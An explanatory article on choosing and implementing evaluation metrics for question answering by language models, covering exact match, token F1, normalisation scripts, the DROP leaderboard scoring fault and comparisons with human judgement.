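# Choosing evaluation metrics for question answering by language models: exact match, token F1, execution accuracy and program accuracy

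## What is being scored, and how a score can be wrong

Question answering is the task of giving a short, checkable answer to a question in ordinary language. Researchers measure how well a language model does this by using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. Each question has a reference answer, the stored answer that counts as right, and usually comes with a source in which to look for the answer (a passage, a table or both). A scoring rule compares the model's answer with the reference answer and returns a number. The model's score is the average of these numbers over all the questions.

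In one item from SQuAD, an early and widely used test, the passage explains that precipitation is water vapour that condenses and falls under gravity. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the reference answer is "gravity". Any sensible rule would accept "gravity" from a model, but a rule that requires identical wording would reject "It falls because of gravity", which gives the same answer.

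### The tests

Three of the tests in this field require short answers from text. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) has 107,785 questions on Wikipedia passages, and every answer is a span, a run of words copied from the passage. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) pairs each of a set of Google queries with a Wikipedia page, on which annotators marked a long answer (typically a paragraph) and, where they could, a short one. A common variant, NQ-Open, omits the page, so the system has to find the answer itself. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions, most of which need facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph, and some of which have a yes or no answer.

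*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 96,567 questions, written by crowd workers, that call for operations such as counting, sorting or subtraction over a passage. One passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks how many more dollars it sold for than that estimate. The reference answer is 4300000.

The remaining two tests use company reports, where some figures are in a table and others are in the paragraphs around it. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) has 16,552 questions about such reports and stores a scale, such as thousand, million or percent, with each answer that needs one. *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has 8,281 questions written by finance professionals. Each comes with a reference program, which is the sequence of operations an annotator wrote to compute the reference answer. For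 example, one report mentions credit lines of $746 million, of which $554 million was still available, and the question asks how much the company had drawn. The reference program is subtract(746, 554), which gives 192.

### False positives and false negatives

A scoring rule can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Few researchers know how many of each their own rule produces. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 relied on automated scoring, but only 14 of those 61 compared the scorer with human judgement.

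False negatives are easy to find in text answers. NQ-Open has the question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?" with the reference answer "Peking". Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that "Jicheng" is also correct, but string matching rejects it because it is missing from the stored list. Often the two answers differ only in how the same name is written. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on forecasting by language models, gives the example of a model that writes "the FBI" when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A grader can settle that case by comparing the two strings, but needs to know some Chinese history to accept "Jicheng".

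False positives in text arise most easily under rules that give credit for shared words. If the correct answer is "14 May 2003", the answer "14 May 2002" is wrong but still earns credit for matching two of the three words. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark for answers in list form, describes this failure. Graders that judge meaning can also accept a wrong answer if it is fluent and detailed. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, OpenAI's InstructGPT gave such an answer, naming Jack Nicholson, who, as Kamalloo and colleagues note, won in 1976.

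Both errors can also come from the reference answer itself. NQ-Open lists "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but Kamalloo and colleagues give "Mestizos" as the correct answer. Even a flawless string comparison will reject the right answer here and accept the wrong one. When four experts checked a sample of the annotations in Natural Questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues put the precision of the short answers at 84%, meaning that roughly one in six were judged wrong. They also found that for real queries there is often doubt about whether an answer is acceptable, which no comparison rule can remove.

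With numbers, false negatives come mostly from notation. A model that answers the painting question with "$4.3 million" has the right sum, but a character-by-character comparison with 4300000 rejects it. False positives can occur when a scorer ignores the minus sign. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the scoring code they had inherited from DROP did this, and they changed it to keep the sign. One of their questions asks for the change in the percentage of pre-tax loss from 2018 to 2019. The reference calculation is 39% − 20%, but their model computed 20% − 39%, turning a rise of 19 points into a fall of 19 points. A scorer that drops the sign would mark this answer correct. Similarly, a scorer that reads only the digits would accept the same model's answer of 0.22 million for a closing share price of 0.22.

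Loosening a rule to accept more right answers tends to make it accept more wrong ones too. Stripping punctuation from both answers allows "F.B.I." to match "FBI", but it also turns −19 into 19, so an answer with the wrong sign is marked correct.

These tests mostly use four measures. Exact match and token F1 evaluate text, while execution accuracy and program accuracy apply when the model writes out a calculation.

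| Measure | What it compares | Error it is prone to |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (EM) | The whole answer with the reference answer, after a light clean-up of both | False negatives: a right answer in other words scores 0 |
| Token F1 | The words in the answer with the words in the reference answer | Credit for wrong answers that share many words, and lost credit for right answers that run long |
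| Execution accuracy | The result of running the model's program with the reference answer | False positives: a wrong calculation can land on the right number |
| Program accuracy | The model's program with the reference program | False negatives: a different but valid calculation fails |

Token F1 is a fraction, so a score such as 0.6 counts as accepting or rejecting an answer only once somebody picks a cut-off. Ilia and Aziz applied cut-offs to several measures of this kind and found that the quality of the verdicts was highly sensitive to the cut-off chosen. When they introduced FinQA, Chen and colleagues warned of the tendencies that the table shows for execution accuracy and program accuracy.

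### From copied spans to sentences and code

The people who built the early tests knew that scoring was hard, so they limited the form answers could take. Rajpurkar and colleagues counted easier evaluation as a benefit of using spans rather than free-form answers. When every system has to copy its answer from the same passage, the number of possible phrasings is limited. Dua and colleagues restricted DROP's answers to spans, numbers and dates for much the same reason.

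Exact match and F1 were an imperfect fit even for SQuAD. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, the humans reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches came from extra words, as in "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", and not from disagreement about the answer. By 2019 researchers were moving towards tests with free-form answers. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues concluded in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (2019) that word-overlap measures might be adequate for existing tests but were limiting how complex new ones could be.

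Large language models made the problem much worse, because they answer in sentences unless told otherwise. Kamalloo and colleagues ran 12 systems on 301 questions from NQ-Open and had people judge the answers. InstructGPT, given only the question, scored 12.6% on exact match and 71.4% with the human judges. DPR, an older system that copies spans out of retrieved passages, scored 45.9% on exact match and 58.8% with the judges. DPR therefore led InstructGPT by 33 points on exact match but trailed it by almost 13 when people judged the same answers.

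Verbosity alone can change a score by this much. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of a reference answer "Sweden", for which "Sweden" gets an F1 of 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" gets 0.40 (or 0.50 under a scorer that first drops the article, as SQuAD's does). The paper also reports results on LoCoMo, a test of questions about long personal conversations, using the same model and changing only the wording of the answering prompt. Average F1 was 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole difference, which is larger than many published gaps between systems, to length.

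Scoring problems also affect yes/no questions. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash habitually elaborated on their yes/no answers, which lowered their F1 scores. A model grader, meaning a language model asked to decide whether an answer agrees with the reference answer, did not penalise the elaboration. The two measures still ranked the experimental conditions in the same order, but the gaps between conditions differed in size.

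Programs for numerical questions also moved from small fixed languages to general-purpose code. FinQA's reference programs draw on ten operations, and annotators could use at most five steps, so comparing two programs is manageable. Researchers still report program accuracy for models trained to write in that style, as *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) does. But a general-purpose model will often write Python for a calculation. In one setup from *FinanceReasoning* (2025), a first model works out the reasoning, a second turns it into a Python program, and a computer runs the program to get the number. Two correct Python programs for the same question may have almost no lines in common, so comparing a program with a single reference is nearly useless, and evaluators score the final number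 instead.

### Right, in the requested form, or soundly reached

A reader may want a score to show whether the answers are right, whether they are in the requested format, or whether the model reached them by a sound method. Much confusion about metrics comes from using one number for all three.

How much the form of an answer matters depends on the user. A program that copies each answer into a database field needs "Sweden" and may fail on "The country is Sweden", so the strictness of exact match is useful there. A person reading the reply can use either answer. InstructGPT's 12.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often it gave a right answer in the form of the reference, but a terrible estimate of how often it was right. Kamalloo and colleagues also ran the model with 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt. Exact match rose by 21 points, while accuracy as judged by humans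 rose by only about 4. The samples probably taught the model mostly how long an answer should be.

The difference between form and correctness is even clearer in code, because a computer can check whether a program runs. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, translate arithmetic word problems into Lean, a programming language also used for checking proofs. On problems with two operations, 98.3% of the programs ran and 86.5% returned the reference answer. With six operations, 91.5% still ran, but only 19.5% returned the reference answer. Measuring only whether the programs ran would have missed nearly all of this decline. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the program represents the problem faithfully.

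Soundness of method is the hardest of these to judge from outside. One FinQA question asks for the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's non-vested shares. There were 762 shares (in the report's units) one year and 713 the next, and the value per share was 42 in both years. The reference program multiplies each count by 42, subtracts, and divides by the earlier total, which gives a fall of 6.4%. A model that ignores the value per share and computes (713 − 762) ÷ 762 gets the same answer. This may be a spurious program, one that gets the right answer here by a wrong method and will fail when the value per share changes. But a careful analyst who saw that the value had not changed could cancel it out and write the same formula. Neither execution accuracy nor program accuracy distinguishes the oversight from the shortcut, because the two programs are identical. Execution accuracy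 passes the program. A strict string comparison with the reference program fails it, while the test of mathematical equivalence that Chen and colleagues proposed should pass it, since the 42 cancels out.

Scoring only the answer can miss errors in the method outside arithmetic as well. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions of technical terms, and graded the verdict and the explanation separately. GPT-5.2's verdicts scored almost the same with its reasoning mode on (96.1%) and off (96.2%), but its explanations were almost always correct with reasoning on and contained some mistakes with it off.

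Test designers can partly guard against right answers reached the wrong way. Yang and colleagues had annotators mark the sentences that support each answer, so that an evaluator can check whether a system found the right evidence. They also noted that a system can answer a question like "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" after reading about only one of the bands, and suggested asking instead whether the two come from the same country. Working out that answer requires both articles, though a system that has read neither can still guess yes or no. For questions about company accounts, Chen and colleagues supplied reference programs because explanation and transparency matter more in finance than in most fields. An analyst who plans to repeat a calculation on next year's report needs the method to be right, and a correct number this year is weak evidence that it is.

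## From raw output to exact match and token F1

Exact match and token F1 remain the usual ways to score short text answers. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) counted 14 papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models, and 12 of them used one or the other.

Exact match and token F1 use the same procedure. The evaluator asks the model for a short answer, extracts the final answer from the output, and converts it and the reference answer to a common form. A program then compares the two, keeps the best score if a question has several reference answers, and averages over the questions. The comparison takes a few lines of code, and the steps before it often matter more.

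### Asking for a short answer and finding it

An evaluator who plans to use exact match has to ask the model to be brief. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a study of facts that models know but fail to recall, used a typical instruction: answer directly, give only the exact answer, and leave out explanation and filler. They also put sample questions and answers in the prompt and cut the model off after 50 tokens. (A token in this sense is the unit in which a model generates text, often a piece of a word. In "token F1" a token is normally just a word.)

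Short outputs are harder to get when the model has to reason before it answers, because the output then includes the reasoning. For those runs, Sok and colleagues told the model to think step by step and finish on a new line with "The answer is" and a short answer. A program searched for that phrase, ignoring case and allowing a colon, hyphen or asterisk after it, and took the rest of the text as the answer.

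Extraction adds errors of its own. If a model ends with "The answer is Sweden, since Norway joined later", this kind of program extracts "Sweden, since Norway joined later", and exact match rejects it. If the model omits the phrase "The answer is", the program has nothing to extract. Sok and colleagues marked such outputs as parsing failures and sent them in full to a model grader. If exact match is the only fallback, the answer will almost certainly score 0. Reporting how often extraction failed is useful because a low score with many failures mostly reflects formatting.

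Exact match can score a model far lower than a model grader does. Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, prompted eight models to reason before answering and scored them on four tests. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B got an exact match of 7.1% and Gemma 2 27B got 56.6%. The strictest of the paper's three model graders accepted 84.6% of Mixtral's answers and 89.9% of Gemma's, a gap of about 5 points instead of almost 50. On DROP, Mixtral's exact match was 0.1%. Ho and colleagues point out that some models answer in complete sentences and others repeat part of the question first.

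### Normalisation

The official SQuAD script, of which Hugging Face keeps a copy, normalises both the model's answer and the reference answer before comparing them. It first converts the text to lower case, then deletes punctuation, replaces the words "a", "an" and "the" with a space, and finally reduces each run of whitespace to one space. "The F.B.I., in Washington" becomes "fbi in washington". The SQuAD paper mentions only the punctuation and the articles, so an implementation based on the paper alone could mark "Gravity" as wrong when the reference answer is "gravity".

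These crude rules have some odd side effects. The article rule deletes any "a" that stands alone, so "hepatitis A" becomes "hepatitis", and a model that answers just "hepatitis" scores 1 on both metrics. The band name "The The" becomes an empty string. The script's F1 function returns 0 whenever two answers have no words in common, so a correct answer of "The The" gets an exact match of 1 but an F1 of 0. The script removes only basic keyboard punctuation, so it leaves a curly apostrophe in place and "O’Brien" fails to match "O'Brien".

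Other tests, such as TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, have their own rules. TriviaQA's script, a copy of which is included in Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, replaces punctuation with a space, while SQuAD's deletes it. It also treats curly quotation marks as punctuation and turns underscores into spaces. Suppose the reference answer is "Jean-Paul Sartre" and the model writes "Jean Paul Sartre". TriviaQA's rules make the two identical. SQuAD's rules produce "jeanpaul sartre" and "jean paul sartre", for an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.40. But SQuAD's rules match "FBI" with "F.B.I.", while TriviaQA's don't, because they turn the second into "f b i". If a paper reports "exact match" without naming the script, readers can't tell how it scored such answers.

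Neither script converts number words into digits. *Quasar* (2017), which introduced an early pair of question-answering tests and removed punctuation and articles in the same spirit, reports that its human testers lost marks for entering "0" where the reference answer was "zero". (Number formats cause enough trouble to need rules of their own, which a later section covers.)

### The arithmetic

Exact match is 1 if the two normalised strings are identical and 0 otherwise. Token F1 counts words. Let A be the number of words in the normalised answer, R the number in the normalised reference answer, and C the number they have in common. A repeated word counts towards C only as often as it occurs in both. Then:

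- precision = C ÷ A
- recall = C ÷ R
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2C ÷ (A + R)

If C is 0, F1 is 0. The short form on the right follows by substitution and makes F1 easy to calculate by hand. It also shows that swapping the answer and the reference answer doesn't change F1. When an answer contains the whole reference answer, C equals R, so F1 is 2R ÷ (A + R) and every extra word lowers it. With a one-word reference answer, F1 drops to 0.67 with one extra word, 0.50 with two and 0.40 with three, and a correct ten-word sentence gets 0.18.

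Some evaluators prefer measures that don't penalise extra words. Substring match is 1 if the normalised reference answer appears anywhere in the model's normalised answer, and 0 otherwise. Token recall is the recall defined above, reported without precision.

The table applies SQuAD's normalisation to a few examples. The US Environmental Protection Agency example comes from Ho and colleagues, the two Joe Biden examples come from Li and colleagues, and the two examples about a date in May come from *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The Sweden example is the one from the LoCoMo study in the previous section.

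| Reference answer | Model's answer | Right? | EM | Precision | Token recall | F1 | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Sweden | The country is Sweden | Yes | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| guilty | Not guilty | No | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Joe Biden | Joseph Biden | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
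| Jan 20, 2021 | 2021 | No | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7 May 2023 | Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023. | Yes | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 7 May 2023 | 8 May 2023 | No | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the first row, the answer has four words after normalisation and the reference answer has one. They share one word, so F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.40. Keeping "the" would lower the second row's F1 to 0.40 as well.

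"Not guilty" is the opposite of the reference answer, yet its F1 of 0.67 is higher than the F1 of the two correct answers above it. It also gets a perfect score on substring match and token recall. Of the measures in the table, only exact match scores it 0, but exact match also scores every correct answer there 0.

The Biden examples get the same F1, so no cut-off can accept one and reject the other. Li and colleagues count "Joseph Biden" as right because it is a well-known form of the same name. They count "2021" as wrong because the question asks when Biden became president, and the quiz rules they adopted require an exact date. (They print the precision and recall of the date example the other way round, which makes no difference to F1.)

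In the last two rows, a wrong date scores higher than a correct sentence. Wu and colleagues use this pair to make the same point, but they report a lower F1 for the sentence, 0.375, which is consistent with a scorer that counts the comma and the full stop as words. The sentence also fails substring match, because "7 May 2023" and "May 7, 2023" order the day and month differently. It passes token recall, which ignores order.

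Substring match can also accept wrong answers if the program compares characters instead of whole words. "Romania" would pass when the correct answer is "Oman", and "Nigeria" would pass when it is "Niger". The matching function in llmp, a small Python library, is looser still. It accepts an answer if either string contains the other, so "2021" would pass for "Jan 20, 2021". It needs a special case for empty strings, because every string contains the empty string and a model that wrote nothing would otherwise always be marked correct. Under both substring match and token recall, a model that hedges with "Sweden, Norway or Denmark" gets full credit when the correct answer is "Sweden".

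Token F1 treats an answer as a bag of words, so a long answer can earn credit for sharing common words with the reference answer even when the two are unrelated. *MeeQA* (2023), a test on meeting transcripts whose answers run to long sentences, instead compares the positions of words in the transcript, so a "we" from the wrong sentence earns no credit. This works only for systems that select their answers from the transcript, because a sentence the model composes itself has no positions to compare.

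### Several reference answers and one average

Each question in SQuAD's development and test sets has at least three answers, written by different people. The script scores the model's answer against each one and keeps the highest exact match score and the highest F1. Adding a reference answer can therefore raise a score but never lower it. TriviaQA's script does the same with a list of aliases for each answer.

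Keeping the maximum also favors models when they are compared with people. To get SQuAD's human scores, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer to each question as the human's prediction and the remaining answers as references. A model is scored against all the answers, so it has one more chance to match. *MeeQA* describes the two results as not comparable and corrects for the difference. With n reference answers, it scores the model n times, leaving out a different reference each time, and averages the results.

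Suppose three people wrote the reference answers "monsoon trough", "movement of the monsoon trough" and "trough", and the model answers "monsoon trough". Its exact match is 1 against all three references. Leaving out one reference at a time gives scores of 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67.

Some tests include questions whose answers are not in the source. *MeeQA* gives these an F1 of 1 if the system predicts "no answer" and 0 for anything else. A system that always predicts "no answer" will get an overall F1 equal to the share of unanswerable questions, so it helps to report the score on answerable questions separately.

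The final step averages the scores over all the questions. SQuAD's script counts a missing answer as 0 and keeps the question in the total. If a model answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 60 right, its score is 60%. Dropping the 20 unanswered questions would raise it to 75%.

F1 is averaged per question, so questions with one-word and ten-word answers count equally. An average F1 of 50% doesn't mean that half the answers were right. Ten correct answers like "The country is Sweden", where the reference is "Sweden", average 50%. Five perfect answers and five that share no words with the reference also average 50%. Exact match distinguishes the two sets, but it gives the fully correct one 0% and the other 50%.

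### How much the length of answers changes a comparison

*Quasar* calls these measures "far from perfect" but adds that comparisons between systems may still be meaningful, presumably because a scoring rule that is equally unfair to every system still ranks them correctly. That was a reasonable assumption in 2017, when most systems copied short spans from a passage. It is much less safe when one system answers in two words and another in two sentences.

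The LoCoMo experiment in the previous section shows how much the prompt can change token F1. GPT-4o-mini had the whole conversation in its prompt each time. The lowest of the three F1 scores came from the prompt in the paper on SimpleMem, a system for storing conversations, and the middle one from the prompt in the LoCoMo paper. Two research groups using these published prompts could have reported scores 17 points apart for the same model with the same information. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* therefore dropped token F1 and used a model grader for all its question-answering tests. It notes that the problem is smaller but still present on HotpotQA, where reference answers are short names and dates.

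Wu and colleagues had the same problem and kept F1. They were comparing systems that give a language model a long-term memory, and the official code for these systems used different answering prompts. So they had a language model reduce every answer to its core. They instructed it to find the information that answers the question, remove openings such as "Based on the information provided", leave out explanations, and return the shortest text that still answers accurately. The prompt contained the question and the system's answer but not the reference answer, so the model could not copy the right words from it.

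These are the LoCoMo scores before and after shortening, with Qwen3.5-9B as the language model in every system:

| Memory system | F1 before (%) | F1 after (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 35.93 | 42.89 | +6.96 |
| MemoryOS | 35.72 | 37.36 | +1.64 |
| MemTree | 35.36 | 38.53 | +3.17 |
| Mem0 | 31.40 | 34.55 | +3.15 |
| LightMem | 29.88 | 34.70 | +4.82 |
| A-MEM | 26.90 | 27.62 | +0.72 |

Before shortening, the top three systems were within 0.6 points of each other. Afterwards, Zep led by more than 4 points, MemTree had overtaken MemoryOS, and LightMem had narrowly overtaken Mem0. Under the paper's model grader, MemTree also scored higher than MemoryOS (73% against 64%), and LightMem scored higher than Mem0 (67% against 63%). This is some evidence that shortening removed a distortion and didn't just add noise.

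Shortening the answers recovers only part of the lost credit. Zep's F1 was still 43%, even though the grader accepted 78% of its answers. Some of that gap must come from differences in wording and date format, and some from the grader, which was instructed to be generous.

The shortening model can drop an important qualification or keep the wrong half of an answer, so somebody needs to read a sample of its output. Shortened answers also no longer show whether the original system followed the requested format. Giving every system the same prompt asking for short answers takes less work, but models probably differ in how well they follow it, and the prompt can change an answer's content as well as its length. Either approach is much better than comparing F1 scores from papers that used different prompts.

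### The DROP fault on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023, extraction and normalisation went wrong together in Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The company had recently added DROP to the ranking, using code from EleutherAI's harness, a widely used evaluation library. Hugging Face's account of the problem, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, reports that the overwhelming majority of models had an F1 below 10 out of 100. Models that did well on the ranking's other tests should have done better on DROP too, but only a few did.

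One cause was the order of the normalisation steps. The code first split the text at spaces, vertical bars and hyphens, then deleted punctuation, then converted each numeric piece to a standard decimal form, so that 10 became 10.0. It handled line breaks only after these steps.

In Hugging Face's example, the reference answer is 10. The model wrote 10, followed by two line breaks and the start of an invented passage, "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The code did not split text at line breaks, so it treated "10" and "Passage" as a single piece. Because that piece was not a number, the code did not convert it to "10.0", as it did with the reference answer. A later step separated the two and left a plain "10", which did not match "10.0", so the model's correct answer scored 0.

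The other cause was the stop character, which tells the program to end the model's output. The code used a full stop, so when a model was about to write 12.25, the output ended at 12. Hugging Face and the team behind Zeno, an evaluation tool, looked at five models in detail and found that none had got a single decimal answer right.

Stopping at the first full stop also let other answers run on too long. The prompt contained sample passages and questions, and the better models imitated this layout by giving their answer, starting a new line and inventing the next passage. They added a lot of irrelevant words before they reached a full stop and the program cut them off. Even SQuAD's simpler normalisation would have given the census output an F1 of only 0.22, against 1.00 for "10" alone. Some high-quality models scored lower because they followed the prompt's format.

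Hugging Face tested this explanation by cutting the stored outputs at the first line break and rescoring them. The new DROP scores agreed well with the models' results on other tests, but rescoring could not recover the missing parts of decimal numbers. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the model's output began correctly. Of the remaining outputs, 40% ended in a number that the program might have cut short. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples, and the update that added DROP and two other tests had already taken eight years of GPU time.

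The library had followed DROP's official code very closely, so fixing the scoring meant writing a new version of it. The official code probably caused less trouble when systems returned a bare number or span. Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking. A user's forum post, *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, lists six tests in the ranking's second version, without DROP.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted to the leaderboard because the evaluation of a mathematics test was also broken.

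Faults like the one in DROP are easy to catch before a large run. An evaluator can write a dozen correct outputs, including a decimal, an answer followed by a line break and an answer followed by extra text, and check that the scoring code accepts them.

### Languages other than English

SQuAD's normalisation is designed for English. The documentation of micm-nlp, a Python library that uses the same rules, warns that scores in other languages are not comparable with published English ones, because the code removes only the articles "a", "an" and "the". If the reference answer is "tour Eiffel" and a model writes "la tour Eiffel", the French article stays in, so exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.80. The English equivalent would score 1 on both. The rule also removes words it shouldn't, such as the Spanish "a", which means "to".

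MKQA, a test made of Natural Questions queries translated into 26 languages, has its own normalisation for this reason. Sok and colleagues report that the official code also removes Spanish and Arabic articles. Adding articles to the word list is not enough for Arabic, because its definite article is a prefix attached to the following word.

Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces will treat a typical short answer as one word, and F1 then gives no partial credit. MKQA's code splits the text into characters instead, which makes partial credit very easy to get. In simplified Chinese, Beijing is 北京 and Tokyo is 东京. They share one character out of two, so answering Tokyo when the reference answer is Beijing gets an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0 in English.

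Korean uses spaces, but it attaches endings to nouns. 서울 means "Seoul" and 서울입니다 means "it is Seoul". A program that splits text at spaces finds no word in common between them, so if the reference answer is 서울, the correct answer 서울입니다 gets a token F1 of 0.

Counting characters instead of words can greatly change published F1 scores. Sok and colleagues scored 16 models on MKQA in seven languages. Average exact match was almost the same in Japanese (3.7%) and Korean (3.5%), but average F1 was 25.1% in Japanese and 5.4% in Korean. Their model grader accepted about 17% of the Japanese answers and 14% of the Korean ones, so nearly all of the F1 gap comes from counting characters in Japanese and words in Korean. Sok and colleagues warn against comparing their Chinese and Japanese F1 scores with those of the other languages. Comparing two models within one language is safer if the same code computes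 both scores.

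## Which text scores agree with human judgement

To test a scoring rule, researchers have people mark a sample of answers and check how closely its scores agree with the marks. Some report accuracy, the share of answers for which the rule gives the same verdict as the people. Others report a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 when the scores and the marks are unrelated. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only their order.

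A scoring rule that correlates poorly with human judgement on single answers can still be useful for comparing systems, because it ranks them correctly if its errors affect them all equally.

### From word overlap to learned matching

In 2019 Chen and colleagues rated 1,300 model answers from 1 to 5 for how well they captured the information in the reference answer. They left out exact matches, which any metric can score easily. On the 500 answers from ROPES, a test of cause and effect in which systems copy a span of text, token F1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with the ratings.

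Many ROPES questions offer two options with similar names, so wrong answers share words with right ones. One question asks whether "tip A" or "tip B" would fail to build muscle. The reference answer is "tip B". The model chose "tip A", which got the lowest human rating but an F1 of 0.66. Normalisation probably raised the score. If the script deletes the "A" as an article, the answer becomes "tip", and F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.67. If it keeps the "A", F1 is 0.50.

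Chen and colleagues tested other overlap measures instead of F1 on the other 800 answers, which were in free wording. The best was METEOR, a measure from machine translation that also matches synonyms and word stems. Its correlation with human scores was 0.75 on NarrativeQA, which has questions about books and films, and 0.64 on a test about everyday situations, where answers had fewer words in common with the passage. One NarrativeQA question asks who picks up a package. The reference answer is "drug dealers" and the model answered "two men". In the passage, the two men are drug dealers, so the annotators gave the answer 5 out of 5, but its METEOR score was 0.

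BERTScore, which compares words by their numerical representations in the language model BERT, did worse than the best overlap measure on all three tests. Researchers then began to train scoring models on human scores. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) trained one on MOCHA, their dataset of 40,000 human scores for answers from six tests.

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) defined the raters' task more carefully in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. Raters saw a SQuAD question, its passage, the reference answer and a model's answer. They judged whether the model's answer would tell the person asking at least as much as the reference, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading. An answer that adds useful detail passes this test, but one that drops an important detail fails. F1 can't distinguish these cases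 because swapping the reference and the model's answer doesn't change the score.

Bulian and colleagues gathered 23,260 ratings of answers that did not exactly match the reference, and raters judged 55% of the answer-reference pairs equivalent. In a passage about Nikola Tesla's predictions, "Queen Bees" was equivalent to "women" despite an F1 of 0. Another answer, "P is not equal to NP", scored 0.84 but was wrong, because the reference was "NP is not equal to co-NP". At every level of F1 above zero, a sizeable share of the answers were equivalent. Bulian and colleagues conclude that F1 gives a false impression of degrees of correctness, because an answer with an F1 of 0.6 is not twice as correct as one with 0.3.

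BEM is a small BERT model trained to predict the raters' verdict from the question and the two answers. On test pairs it agreed with the raters 90% of the time. F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 agreed 76% of the time, and choosing the best cut-off on the training data raised this to 83%.

The same study shows how the number of reference answers affects a score. These are the results for three systems on SQuAD, where questions had three references on average:

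| Measure | BiDAF | XLNet | Luke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, all references | 71.62 | 88.60 | 89.76 |
| Token F1, one reference | 73.31 | 86.63 | 87.30 |
| Token F1, all references | 80.79 | 94.15 | 94.99 |
| BEM, one reference | 80.43 | 92.13 | 92.98 |
| BEM, all references | 84.60 | 96.00 | 97.03 |
| Human judgement | 83.25 | 96.67 | 96.76 |

Using all the references instead of one raised F1 by about 7.5 points for each system, and BEM by about 4. The rise was nearly equal for all three systems, so it did not change their order, but it would badly distort a comparison between a paper that used one reference and a paper that used three. Even when a metric ranks systems correctly, the gap between their scores can be meaningless. In the table, Luke is 0.84 points ahead of XLNet on F1, but the two are 0.09 points apart in human judgement, which is within the margin of error.

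### What exact match gets wrong

All three of those systems copied spans. Kamalloo and colleagues included systems that answer in different styles. Ten retrieve passages before answering, and the others are InstructGPT with and without sample answers in its prompt. Two annotators, who could use a search engine, judged 1,490 distinct answers without knowing where each came from. A third annotator judged the 202 answers they disagreed on.

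Exact match rejected 493 answers that the annotators accepted. About half of these (50.3%) expressed the reference answer in different words, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens". Another 20.6% were valid answers missing from the reference list, for questions with several possible answers. For example, the United States Postal Service is a government monopoly but was not listed. A further 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers accounted for about 14%.

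Each type of error needs a different remedy. Kamalloo and colleagues reduced the number of wrongly rejected answers from 493 to 149 by using InstructGPT as a grader, and to 217 by using BEM. Both graders handled differences in wording and detail well. They did less well on questions with several possible answers, and hardly better than exact match when the question or the reference answer was flawed.

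The study also compared each measure's ranking of the 12 systems with the ranking from the annotators' verdicts. Kendall's correlation is the share of system pairs that the measure puts in the same order as the annotators, minus the share it puts in the opposite order, adjusted for ties. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, leaves out the two InstructGPT entries.

| Measure | All 12 systems | The ten retrieval systems |
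|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Token F1 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| BEM | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| InstructGPT as grader | 0.75 | 0.92 |

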